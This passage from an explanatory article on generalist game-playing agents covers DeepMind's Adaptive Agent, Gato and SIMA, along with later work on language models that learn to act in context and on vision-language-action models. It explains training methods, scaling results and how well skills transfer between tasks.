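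The second ingredient is a memory that can retrieve particular past steps. The XLand agents used a recurrent network, but the Adaptive Agent uses a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It stores a separate record for each of many past steps and retrieves the relevant ones through attention, a learned comparison between the current step and the stored ones. The standard version can use information from up to 1,800 steps back, enough for six trials of the maximum length. When the team compared networks of equal size, the plain recurrent network failed to adapt. Adding attention to it recovered most of the Transformer's performance, so attention seems to matter more than the rest of the Transformer's design.

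The third ingredient is a curriculum that picks tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. The team tried two versions. One extends the filter from the original XLand training and compares the agent with a policy that does nothing. The other, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent still seems to have much to learn. It measures this by the agent's surprise,

$$\big|\,r_t+\gamma\,\hat v_{t+1}-\hat v_t\,\big|,$$

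where $\hat v_t$ is the agent's estimate at step $t$ of the reward still to come. If the estimate was accurate, the reward just received plus the discounted new estimate should roughly equal the old one. The curriculum averages this surprise over the last trial only. Surprise in early trials is normal for an agent that is still experimenting, but surprise in the last trial suggests that it hasn't yet worked the task out. A new task enters the archive if it scores higher than the lowest task there.

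Both versions worked far better than picking tasks at random, and prioritised replay worked better than the other version when the agent got many trials. Neither selects directly for difficulty, yet the selected tasks grew more complex as the agent improved, for example by involving more rules.

Large networks also needed a teacher network at the start of training. A network with 265 million Transformer parameters performed poorly when trained from scratch, worse than one with 23 million. The team therefore trained the small network first and used distillation from it to start the large one's training. The large network then clearly overtook its teacher. During distillation, the student chooses its own actions, and the teacher supplies the action probabilities it would have used in the same situations. Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size and the total amount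 of experience was equal. The team speculates that a fresh student avoids harmful representations formed early in training.

The team also tested how performance changes with scale:

| What changed | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer size | 6 to 265 million parameters | Higher scores, especially with more trials and on harder tasks |
| Reach of memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, even when the whole episode already fitted |
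| Size of task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | Higher scores with the larger pool, and a bigger gain for the larger network |
| Variety of arenas | One empty room or 4,000 worlds | In the empty room, networks above 42 million parameters did worse; with varied worlds, gains continued to at least 75 million |

The last comparison is the least certain because the two groups of agents had different teachers. When total computation was held equal, the best Transformer had about 57 million parameters and larger ones did worse, although the team suspects that its software ran the larger ones inefficiently. Most of the ablations used one training run per setting, but five repeated runs of one configuration differed little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04 in the median score.

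### Results over more trials

The final single-player agent has 353 million parameters, about half of them in the Transformer. It trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at normal speed. This took five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips, including the time to train the teacher.

DeepMind tested the agent on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. Each score is the agent's reward in the final trial divided by the best reward of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. Given a single trial, the agent did as well as one trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not reduced its zero-shot skill. With more trials it improved on over 80% of the tasks. Scores rose most between one trial and two, but continued to rise up to 13 trials, more than twice the maximum in training. A separate agent, trained half on cooperative two-player tasks, improved on almost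 90% of its test set. Pairs of these agents came to divide the work.

The Adaptive Agent stopped adapting after about 13 trials. When the team trained an agent on up to 24 trials and extended its memory to match, the agent kept improving over episodes of more than 30 minutes. Longer training episodes helped even without the extra memory, but extending only the memory did not help because the agent had never learned to use it.

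DeepMind also recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-written tasks, after practising on 23 others. Because people can't forget a task between episodes, each person attempted a given task only once, with between one and eight trials. The median score rose with more trials for both people and the agent, and on most tasks the agent's rose at least as steeply. This supports the claim that the agent adapts on a human timescale, though that timescale covers only the test, which followed centuries of simulated play. The results are weaker evidence about whether people or the agent are better at the tasks, because the players reported lag and the agent had far more practice with the controls.

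People and the agent differed on individual tasks in ways the medians don't show. People could solve Spacer Tool, where the player must use a third object to push two others together, because touching either of the two with hand or body destroys it. The agent could not, and the team notes that such situations are extremely rare in its training tasks. The agent solved one version of Small Workstation that people could not, where the player must combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking them off. All the rules were visible in that version, so the difficulty was probably in handling the objects.

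### Learning from a demonstration

The team also tested whether the agent could learn from a demonstration shown from its own first-person view. A fine-tuned copy of the agent controlled the avatar in the first trial while the agent received its usual observations, and the agent took control after that. Its training had never included such demonstrations. On the median task, the agent did better with the demonstration than without it at every number of trials, but not as well as the demonstrator.

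Demonstrations worked best for short routes and for solutions with at most two production rules. In one navigation task, the agent tended to take the left path, which was a dead end. After a single demonstration by a human expert, it reliably went right. When a solution had three or more rules, the agent usually remembered only some of them and went back to experimenting. Demonstrations of long routes gave little benefit, probably because they didn't fit in memory. In some tasks the agent knocked objects out of place, which left it in situations the demonstration had not covered.

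Human demonstrations did not help with Spacer Tool either. Across the six tasks where DeepMind tried them, a successful demonstration never gave the agent an ability it otherwise lacked. The agent can use its memory to choose among skills it learned in training.

### Adaptation that comes from text

Language models also adapt in context, but they first developed this ability without being rewarded for it. Predicting text is easier for a model that picks up patterns from earlier in a document and continues them, and the same ability lets it follow examples in a prompt. It may or may not also let a model learn to act.

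In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving leading models of the time recordings of expert play and then asking them to choose actions. The models included GPT-4o, o1 and several versions of Gemini. The six tasks were chess, tic-tac-toe, crosswords, a simple grid world, an Atari game and controlling a simulated cheetah. The prompts contained up to 512 complete episodes and up to a million tokens, the word fragments that such models process.

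In most cases, the number of demonstrations made little difference. The models almost always lost at chess to a deliberately weakened program. None beat random play on the Atari game, where they tended to repeat actions even though holding down the fire button releases only one shot. However, Gemini models steadily improved in some versions of the grid world, and two of OpenAI's reasoning models reached expert level at tic-tac-toe with 256 demonstrations. On the cheetah task, one or two demonstrations helped most models, but further ones made them worse.

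The Adaptive Agent and the language models in LMAct were given different tests, so their results don't show that the agent can learn from demonstrations where language models cannot. The agent saw a demonstration of the same task it then had to perform, in the same arena, whereas LMAct's test episodes began from different starting states. LMAct's control experiment, in which the models only had to replay the episode in their prompt, was closer to the Adaptive Agent's test, and all but one of the models did well on it. Ruoss and colleagues also never showed the models any rewards, so they measured imitation and not learning by trial and error.

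More recent work does measure trial and error, and language models do much better there. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models small grid games whose rules they had to discover. The models received the positions as text, with colours instead of descriptive names such as "key". Most of them needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while conventional reinforcement learning agents, trained from scratch on each game, needed orders of magnitude more. The best model solved 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for people. However, the prompt included general hints about grid games and about discovering rules. The comparison is also of little use for judging the Adaptive Agent, because the conventional agents had no chance to learn from other games first.

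Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out prior knowledge in *Learn2Play Bench* by inventing 20 text games with odd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch earns a promotion and hard work does not. Models played each game five or ten times and could use their records of earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra gained 23 and 24 points on a normalised scale between their early and late attempts. In simpler set-ups, an older model, Claude Opus 5, gained 11 points when its prompt included the full history and lost 5 when it kept nothing from earlier attempts. The improvement depends on memory, as it does for the Adaptive Agent.

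The same study found that some models improved much more slowly when characters or layouts changed between attempts, even though the underlying rule stayed the same. Agents also tended to settle for a strategy that partly worked. On average, the best human player in each game reached a higher peak score than any of the models, though the strongest models had higher average scores.

Language models also depend heavily on the software around them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of games without instructions, so players must discover both the goal and the rules. AI systems at first struggled with these games unless they had substantial outside support. *Twin* (2026) reports that one strong model scored 7.8% on such games when it played directly and 61.1% when it could work through a standard coding tool. The Adaptive Agent has no such tool and keeps everything in its network's memory, but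 it never has to guess its goal.

Prior knowledge can also hinder learning. According to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a model's expectations about video games help it learn an unknown game within a few hundred moves if they fit that game. If they don't, the model may treat each new result as support for the wrong theory. The Adaptive Agent also has expectations, such as its preference for the left path, but they come from XLand.

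### Rewarding language models for learning

Researchers have since combined the two approaches by applying meta-reinforcement learning to pretrained language models. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let a model make up to three attempts at a task and write a short reflection after each failure. During training, an action gets credit for later reward in the same attempt and for reward in subsequent attempts, with a separate discount applied across attempts. The designers can therefore adjust how much success in later attempts counts without changing the weight given to reward over the next few moves, which the Adaptive Agent's single discount doesn't allow. Success rates were 11 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 points higher on Minesweeper and 19 points higher on a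 simulated shopping site.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to learn from earlier attempts at some games also does so in others. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on five games, including Wordle, Minesweeper and blackjack. The reward was the number of successes in three attempts. They then tested the model on two games that were not part of this training, a maze with an unknown layout and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The table gives the success rate on the third attempt.

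| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22% | 27% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning across three attempts | 55% | 59% |

Only the model trained across attempts kept improving from one attempt to the next in both games. After a failure, the model trained on single attempts explored nearly as many new states as the other model, so much of the difference may lie in how well each model uses what it has found. Larger models gained most on the third attempt, and the largest did slightly worse on the first. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that larger models may spend early attempts gathering information, a behaviour the Adaptive Agent lacks. The evidence is thin because they chose each model's checkpoint by its success on the third attempt.

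This is wider transfer than DeepMind showed, because the test games have different rules and actions from the training games. But Qwen3 had very probably read about mazes and Mastermind during pretraining, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from a general skill of learning and how much from prior knowledge of the games. The Adaptive Agent wasn't pretrained on text, so it is clearer evidence that reward alone can teach a network to adapt quickly.

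Extending such adaptation without pretraining has proved difficult. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024), in *XLand-100B*, released the complete learning histories of agents on nearly 30,000 tasks in an open, simplified grid-world version of XLand, so that others could train networks to learn in context from recordings. The common methods they tried struggled with new and varied tasks, even in this simpler world. DeepMind's agent instead gathered its own experience under a curriculum, so these results don't show that DeepMind's method would fail elsewhere. Whether it would is unknown, because DeepMind never tested the Adaptive Agent outside XLand.

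## What did Gato carry over between text, images and control?

Gato, unlike the Adaptive Agent, works in hundreds of environments with different physics, controls and graphics, and it also trained on text and photographs. Its experiments gave little evidence that knowledge from text and images helps an agent to act. Training on some control tasks made related ones easier to learn, but training on text and images alone helped on only one of four held-out tasks and made learning worse on two.

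### Everything becomes a sequence

Gato is a Transformer that predicts the next token in a sequence, as a language model does. Reed and colleagues therefore had to turn every kind of data into a sequence:

| Data | Conversion | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Split into word fragments | 0 to 31,999 |
| Button presses and other discrete values | Kept as whole numbers | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint angles, torques and other continuous values | Sorted into 1,024 bins | 32,000 to 33,023 |
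| Images | Cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which a small network turns into vectors | None |

Continuous values need an extra step because some sensor readings are far larger than others. Values that may fall outside the range from −1 to 1 first pass through the function

$$F(x)=\operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(100|x|+1)}{\ln(100\cdot 256+1)},$$

which preserves small differences near zero and squeezes large values together. A joint velocity of 2, for example, becomes 0.52. This falls into bin 779, so the network receives token 32,779.

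Gato turns each moment of play into observation tokens, a separator and then action tokens. A button press can have the same token number as a word fragment, so the shared vocabulary does not give words and actions a shared meaning. The network has to learn any connection between them.

Training minimises

$$-\sum_{l} m_l \log p_\theta(s_l\mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1}),$$

where $s_l$ is the token at position $l$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives it. The mask $m_l$ is 1 for text and recorded actions and 0 for everything else. On text, this is ordinary language modelling. On recorded play, it is behavioural cloning. Gato receives images and sensor readings as context but never has to predict them, so it gets no direct training in how the world responds to its actions.

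Gato didn't have to discover any of the behaviour in the recorded play for itself. The recordings cover 596 control tasks and about 1.5 trillion tokens. In *Gato's generalisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the researcher Oliver Sourbut points out that many of the expert agents that supplied them had practised for more than 100 million steps each.

### A demonstration as the prompt

Two tasks can use the same robot in the same scene, so the first image may not reveal what the agent should do. To resolve this, Reed and colleagues begin a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt, which is a piece of another episode recorded from the same expert on the same task. Half of the prompts come from the end of the episode and so tend to show the finished result, while the rest come from random points.

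At test time, the prompt is normally the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. Gato then receives the current observation, generates an action one token at a time, and receives the next observation. A user who wants a particular block stacked therefore supplies a recording of the stacking rather than a description. Some environments, such as BabyAI, a grid world with commands in a small artificial language, also include written instructions in the observations.

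The prompt determines which of its learned tasks Gato performs. Reed and colleagues had hoped that demonstrations in the prompt could also teach it new tasks, but they were too long for enough of them to fit in its 1,024-token context window. By Sourbut's estimate, the window holds roughly 50 frames of an Atari game. Reed and colleagues therefore had to fine-tune Gato's weights for new tasks, whereas the Adaptive Agent could learn short solutions from a demonstration held in its memory.

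### Scores and size

Gato's full network has 1.18 billion parameters. It scored above 50% of the expert's level on more than 450 of 604 tasks, on a scale where random play counts as zero. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 of 51 Atari games. On BabyAI's hardest level it scored 75%, while two earlier systems trained on that level alone had scored 77% and 90%.

Sharing one network among so many tasks seems to have made Gato worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on Atari alone, and it beat the average human score on 44 games. Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training mix, so Gato may have had too little practice or too little capacity. Either way, its other training data did not make up for the difference. Reed and colleagues take the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, but say they kept the network small enough to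 control a real robot in real time.

The Gato paper compares networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same amount of training data, the larger networks scored higher on average across the control domains. Because these tasks were in the training set, the result shows that larger networks are better at learning many skills together, but not whether learning one skill helps with another.

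### Four held-out tasks

To measure transfer, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data, then fine-tuned 364-million-parameter networks on a small set of demonstrations of each task. One network had already trained on all the remaining data, another only on tasks from the same domain as the held-out one, and a third only on text and images. The fourth started with random weights.

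| Held-out task | Best starting point | Text and images alone, compared with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (DeepMind Control Suite) | All data, then same domain | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm (Meta-World) | All data, narrowly ahead of same domain | Worse |
| Foraging for apples (DeepMind Lab) | Same domain, with no visible gain from adding other data | Better |
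| Boxing (Atari) | Random weights | Worse |

The first two tasks do show transfer across domains, since training on the full mix beat training on data from the same domain. Both tasks give the agent numerical readings instead of images, and text and images alone did not help with either. The extra benefit therefore probably came from other control tasks. No network was trained on all the control data without text and images, so the benefit could also have come from combining them with control data.

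Reed and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped on the apple task because DeepMind Lab's images look fairly natural, so features learned from captioned photographs may be useful there. They suggest it hurt on Boxing because the game's screen looks very different from everything else in the training data. Even the network pretrained on other Atari games did worse on Boxing than one starting from random weights.

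The experiment is weaker evidence about language than it seems. It never separates text from images, and Sourbut proposed additional training runs without image data to find out how much of the benefit comes from vision. Language would also have little chance to help with these tasks, since almost nothing in a text corpus bears on the torque that swings up a pole, and a network of 364 million parameters is a weak language model. The results show that adding this text and these images did little for motor skills, but not whether a capable language model would help an agent understand an unfamiliar request.

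The reported scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each network every 100 steps during fine-tuning, smoothed the scores, and reported the highest smoothed value. They did this for every starting point, so it affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between them.

### Stacking blocks

Reed and colleagues also tested Gato on a robot arm that had to stack one object on another. With shapes absent from training, Gato succeeded in 50% of attempts without fine-tuning, compared with 49% for an earlier system built for the task. In another test, Gato had to stack blue on green, although the robot data in its training always had red on blue. After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations of the new task, it succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded in one attempt out of 200.

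Pretraining clearly helped, but we can't tell from this comparison which data was responsible. A simulated version that compared networks with different starting points gives a better idea. The network pretrained only on stacking did best overall. One pretrained only on the Control Suite, which has no text and no robot stacking, beat the one pretrained on the full mix, both without fine-tuning and with a lot of it. Reed and colleagues conclude that Gato may not be using what it learned from text when it adapts to robot tasks.

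In simulation, larger networks generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to the new shapes. This is better evidence for scaling than the scores on familiar tasks, though the transfer was only from one stacking task to another.

### General intelligence or a store of skills

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, responded to the work by saying "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over", The Decoder reported. He listed bigger models, better memory, more kinds of data and more efficient computation as the remaining work. Supporters of this view could point out that a single set of weights handled hundreds of tasks with a fairly standard design. Earlier researchers had struggled to train one network even on several Atari games, because learning one game interfered with learning another. Gato's scores also rose as the network got bigger, and it was small compared with language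 models of the time.

Critics replied that putting many skills into one network doesn't make the skills general. The Next Web's *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022) compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games. In the same article, Mike Cook of the research collective Knives and Paintbrushes warned that outsiders might wrongly expect such a system to learn another ten or fifty tasks easily. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, cited Gato's unreliable answers and quoted DeepMind's Murray Shanahan, who saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would produce human-level generalisation. VentureBeat's *Is DeepMind's Gato the world's first AGI* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also thought larger models would not be enough without new concepts.

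Sourbut, the most specific critic, considers Gato "no more general than the collection of experts" it learned from. He guesses that the network recognises each domain from telltale features of the input and mostly handles the domains separately. One could test this by checking how early in the network a simple classifier can identify the domain. He also suggests that some of the gain from pretraining may have nothing to do with shared knowledge, because random weights are a poor starting point and almost any training may move them to one that makes learning easier.

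The console comparison goes too far, because Gato's pretraining made the pole and assembly tasks easier to learn, while storing one game on a console never makes another easier to learn. But the gains came mainly from related tasks, and a developer might do as well on a new skill by fine-tuning the closest expert. This isn't possible when the recordings come from people or slow search programs, which leave no network to fine-tune. Training one network on recordings can therefore be useful even without broad transfer.

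The critics have the better case on transfer from text to action. Later progress in language models doesn't change this experiment's results. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato did not fully benefit from its shared framework, but expected unified models to improve.

### Transfer in later agents

Gato had no capable language model to build on, but most of its successors start from one. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), for example, adapts a pretrained text-and-image model to manipulate objects with robots, navigate, play video games and control user interfaces, first with demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. Pretrained vision and language models fine-tuned to output actions in this way are called vision-language-action models. An early one, Google's RT-2, represented actions as tokens, as Gato had, but *Large Multimodal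 Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) credits it with transferring knowledge from pretraining to robot control.

In a controlled comparison, *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned a range of pretrained models into robot policies by adding less than 1% new parameters, and tested them in three simulators. The pretrained models consistently did better than networks trained from scratch. But a model's performance on general tests poorly predicted how well it controlled a robot. Fine-tuning the vision part mattered more than fine-tuning the language part, which fits Gato's apple result, where the likely benefit was in vision.

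Language contributes more when the test requires it. Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained 89 robot policies from a pretrained model in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, varying the data they added to the robot demonstrations. Adding several kinds of vision-language data improved performance on unseen tasks and made the policies better at following instructions. With robot data alone, the model lost some of its understanding of images and text. Mixing text, images and control, as Gato did, can therefore work well if the model already has knowledge worth preserving. Turning robot actions into discrete tokens gave no significant benefit, so transfer probably doesn't depend on a common format like Gato's.

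Other work suggests that the format matters if it gives actions a meaning in language. *LAP* (2026) describes low-level robot movements in ordinary words during training, and its model transfers zero-shot to new robot bodies. A common action space for different robots was not enough for this transfer. Gato's numbered bins also give different bodies a common format, but they do not connect movements with the words for them.

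Even in a strong pretrained model, language ability may not carry over to actions. *APT* (2026) reports tests in which the robot model π0.5 handled changed layouts well but failed on unfamiliar instructions. Training the action part of the network before joining it to the language model substantially improved the results. *LA4VLA* (2026) also found consistent gains from first training the model to produce movements from instructions and robot readings, without images. Both methods train the connection between words and movements directly, which Gato's training mix did only in the few environments with written instructions.

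Language knowledge also seems to transfer better to choosing an action than to carrying it out. In *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), general-purpose models failed in most episodes when they had to predict a robot gripper's 3D position. They succeeded far more often when they passed short written sub-goals to a trained action model.

*NitroGen* (2026) tested transfer between games in much the same way as Gato's Boxing test. It pretrained a network on many games, fine-tuned it on a held-out one, and compared it with a network trained from scratch with the same design, fine-tuning data and computation. As with Gato, pretraining helped most where the new task resembled the old ones. The average relative improvement was 10% on a dungeon game seen from above at an angle and 25% on a 3D action role-playing game, a genre better represented in the training data. In the 3D game, combat improved by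 52% and navigation by 25%, but tasks specific to that game improved by only 5%.

*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, combines knowledge from language and gameplay. It was trained on more than 500 billion tokens of gameplay and other multimodal data, with keyboard and mouse actions as the common format. It roughly doubled the previous best success rate on a set of Minecraft tasks and came close to first-time human players in unfamiliar 3D browser games. These results on new games are much stronger than Gato's, but the scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from language and how much from training on far more gameplay.

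## How did the first SIMA agent turn written instructions into actions?

Gato's training seldom connected words with movements. DeepMind built the first SIMA agent around that connection, pairing all of its training gameplay with instructions. The agent learned to copy what people do when they carry out an instruction, and during play an extra calculation strengthened the instruction's influence on its actions. Training on many games made it better at each of them, and some of its skills, mostly those that many 3D games share, carried over to games it had never played.

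### Screen in, keyboard and mouse out

The agent receives the on-screen images and an instruction in ordinary English, and it outputs key presses, mouse movements and clicks. It has no access to the game's code, internal state or score. Because people play through the same interface, recordings of their play can serve directly as training data, and developers can connect the agent to a new game without designing new inputs and outputs.

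The games keep running while the agent chooses an action, so the scene has changed by the time the action reaches the game. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict what a player did slightly after the latest image, and they kept the same offset when the agent played.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), mentions four research environments and nine commercial games from eight studios. The games include No Man's Sky, in which players explore planets and fly spaceships; Valheim, a Norse survival game; and Goat Simulator 3, in which a goat wreaks havoc. The research environments are simpler. In Construction Lab, for example, the agent builds things from connecting blocks. All the games and research environments show a 3D world through the character's eyes or from over its shoulder.

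### Two ways to pair words with play

DeepMind collected its recordings in two ways. In the first, one person played freely, then watched the recording and wrote instructions that would have led to those actions. In the second, called setter-solver, one person watched the game and gave instructions while another controlled the character. An earlier DeepMind project, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), used the same arrangement in a simulated playroom.

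Setter-solver recordings tie words to actions more closely because the instruction comes first and causes what follows. *SIMA 2* points out that labels written in hindsight have no causal link to what the player intended. Suppose a player wanders over a hill, comes across a cave, and later labels the clip "find the cave". The player wasn't looking for a cave, so an agent that imitates the clip learns to respond to "find the cave" by wandering. A solver given the same instruction will search, so the recording will show how a person searches.

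An accurate label can still be useless for training if the image already gives the action away. A player who stands in front of a tree with an axe will usually chop it down, so a network can predict the next action without reading "chop down the tree". For an action $a$, observations $o$ and an instruction $g$, the benefit of reading the instruction is

$$\log \pi(a\mid o,g)-\log \pi(a\mid o).$$

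If the instructions in the data add almost nothing to what the screen already reveals about the player's next action, training does little to make the network use them. *CAST* (2025) identifies this problem in robot policies, which may ignore instructions and still achieve high accuracy in training. The setter, who gives the instructions, can help by telling a player standing at a tree to turn round and go to the boat, because then only the instruction explains what the player does.

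Setters may still ask for the obvious thing, so the method doesn't guarantee that an agent needs the instruction to choose its actions. *CAST* pairs the same scene with several instructions. A vision-language model proposes an alternative instruction, and a simple policy that already understands commands such as "turn left" supplies the matching movement. DeepMind did not do this when collecting SIMA's data, and Abi Raad and colleagues did not compare agents trained on each kind of recording, so we don't know how much the setter-solver data helped.

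### From images and words to key presses

The network combines two large pretrained vision models with parts that start from random weights. The parameter counts come from a shorter version of the paper by Abi Raad and colleagues.

| Part | Starting point | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC, 400 million parameters | Pretrained to match details of images with text | Turns screen images into features |
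| Phenaki, 1.1 billion parameters | Pretrained to predict video | Turns recent frames into features |
| Text encoder | Random weights | Turns the instruction into features |
| Transformers, including one with a memory | Random weights | Combine these features with information from earlier steps |
| Policy network | Random weights | Outputs the next eight keyboard and mouse actions |

DeepMind fine-tuned both vision models on its own recordings, SPARC by behavioural cloning and Phenaki by video prediction. Phenaki could in principle generate video of possible futures for the agent to choose between, but SIMA uses only the model's internal features.

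This fine-tuning may matter a good deal. In *GATS*, Żołna, Cabi and colleagues (2024) tested Phenaki in an agent that pushes blocks around a simulated table. When the agent could only read features from the original model, it succeeded in 24.2% of episodes. Fine-tuning Phenaki to predict video of the same table, without action labels, raised the figure to 74.8%. The original model did poorly partly because the agent gave it five frames at a time, whereas it had been trained on eleven. They also solved the problem by letting the rest of the agent alter Phenaki's internal activity without changing its weights.

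SIMA's policy gives a probability for a sequence of eight actions,

$$\pi(a_t,\dots,a_{t+7}\mid o_1,\dots,o_t,g),$$

and DeepMind trained it by behavioural cloning. The network also learns to predict whether the goal has been completed, as an additional training task.

The agent was trained mostly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. Short tasks such as "climb the ladder" recur in many games, and a user can chain them into longer tasks. The agent can't plan these sequences itself. Google DeepMind wanted future agents to handle tasks such as "Find resources and build a camp".

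### Strengthening the instruction

An agent can understand an instruction and still fail to follow it. The Minecraft agent in *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) often ignored its instructions and did what players generally do. The researchers corrected this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generators that DeepMind also adopted for SIMA.

The network first computes a score, called a logit, for every possible action, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Guidance computes the logits twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

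$$\ell_{\text{guided}}(a)=\ell(a\mid o,g)+\lambda\big[\ell(a\mid o,g)-\ell(a\mid o)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the logit and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. At $\lambda=0$ the agent acts as it normally would.

Suppose a character is walking along a path and the user types "jump". To keep the example simple, the agent has only two actions:

| | Jump | Walk |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the instruction | 1.0 | 1.2 |
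| Logit without the instruction | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Difference | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Guided logit at $\lambda=1$ | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The instruction makes jumping much more likely, but the habit of walking is so strong that walking still has the higher logit, with a probability of 55%. Guidance raises the probability of jumping to 69%. In this example, any guidance strength above 0.2 makes jumping the more likely action.

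In terms of probabilities, the guided policy is proportional to

$$\pi(a\mid o,g)\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid o,g)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\right]^{\lambda}.$$

The fraction is the factor by which the instruction raises or lowers the probability of an action. If the agent doesn't know a word and the instruction leaves its action probabilities unchanged, the fraction is 1 for every action and guidance has no effect. Guidance can therefore make an agent act on what it has learned about language, but it can't teach SIMA new words. Too much guidance also harms performance, which for the Minecraft agent peaked at a strength of about 5 to 7 and then declined.

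A single network can produce logits both with and without the instruction if the instruction is sometimes hidden during training. Lifshitz and colleagues hid the goal 10% of the time, and Żołna and colleagues hid the text 2% of the time.

The benefit of guidance varies greatly between agents. With guidance, the Minecraft agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood. In the block-pushing experiments, guidance raised success from 83.2% to 89.0% for an agent with an image model and from 73.6% to 76.8% for the agent with Phenaki. SIMA did noticeably worse when Abi Raad and colleagues removed guidance, but still far better than an agent trained without instructions. SIMA must have learned to follow instructions mainly from its training data, and guidance added to the effect. The SIMA test covered only three research environments, so it doesn't show how much guidance helps in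 commercial games, where players' habits may be stronger.

Pretrained language knowledge does not remove the problem. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes vision-language-action models for robots in which visual input still overrides the instructions. The paper's remedy works like SIMA's, except that it exaggerates the difference between two predicted movements instead of two sets of logits.

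### Training on many games

Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA on 1,485 tasks in seven environments, four of them commercial games. The tasks ranged from "look up" and "jump" to "cut the potato" and "go to the HUB terminal".

Scoring these tasks is hard because commercial games rarely show whether a player has followed an arbitrary instruction. In No Man's Sky and Valheim, software could sometimes detect success from text on the screen. For other tasks, judges who had played the game for at least 16 hours watched videos of the agent, usually five judges to a video. They had to fail an attempt if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. Measuring how well the agent predicted human actions in recordings not used for training would have taken much less work. Behavioural cloning improves this kind of prediction, but beyond the most basic skills, it was at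 most weakly related to success in play.

SIMA did best in two of the research environments, Playhouse and WorldLab, and worse in Construction Lab and the commercial games. It had particular difficulty with combat, tool use and building. Marino (2024) hypothesizes in *Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents* that the agent struggles when a task needs precise control.

To test whether training on many games helped, Abi Raad and colleagues trained a specialist agent for each environment, using the same pretrained vision models but only that environment's recordings. SIMA's success rate was on average 67% higher than the specialists', and it was significantly better in all seven environments. The 67% is a relative improvement, so if a specialist succeeded in 20% of tasks, an average gain would bring SIMA to about 33%.

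Gato, by contrast, had done worse on Atari than a network trained on Atari alone. SIMA's environments have more in common than Gato's. The agent uses a keyboard and mouse in all of them, and most skills for moving through a 3D world are useful in all of them.

The comparison with specialists is fairly well controlled, since nearly all the agents trained for the same 1.2 million steps, though SIMA divided its steps among all its environments. But a specialist that repeats a small set of recordings may memorise them, which would make it a weaker baseline. DeepMind guarded against this only for Goat Simulator 3, where it had little data, by choosing the specialist's best point in training. It also trained each specialist only once, compared with three runs for SIMA.

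### Compared with experienced players

On a further set of tasks in No Man's Sky, SIMA succeeded in 34% of attempts, while people who knew the game and had helped record the training data succeeded in 60%. The judges used the same standards for both and did not know that some of the videos showed human play.

The players' score is low partly because the judges were strict. They failed one player for opening the starship menu before following the instruction to "recharge the mining beam", and another for switching to analysis mode after being told to "mine oxygen". Judges also disagreed about ambiguous tasks, so even a perfect player might not reach 100%. SIMA's 34% is therefore better than it first appears, but still well below the score of the people it learned to imitate.

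### Games left out of training

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, treats playing an unseen game as a separate test from playing several familiar ones, because a new game can change what the actions mean and what the player's goal is. DeepMind ran this test by training additional agents, each on all the environments but one, and then testing each agent zero-shot in the environment left out of its training.

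On average, these agents did nearly as well as the specialists that had trained on the missing environment, reaching roughly 90% of their performance according to a chart in Google DeepMind's announcement. However, the zero-shot agents used the same vision models as SIMA, and DeepMind had fine-tuned those models on images from some of the environments it treated as new. In these cases, part of the agent's network had already adapted to the game's appearance, even though the agent had never learned to act in the game.

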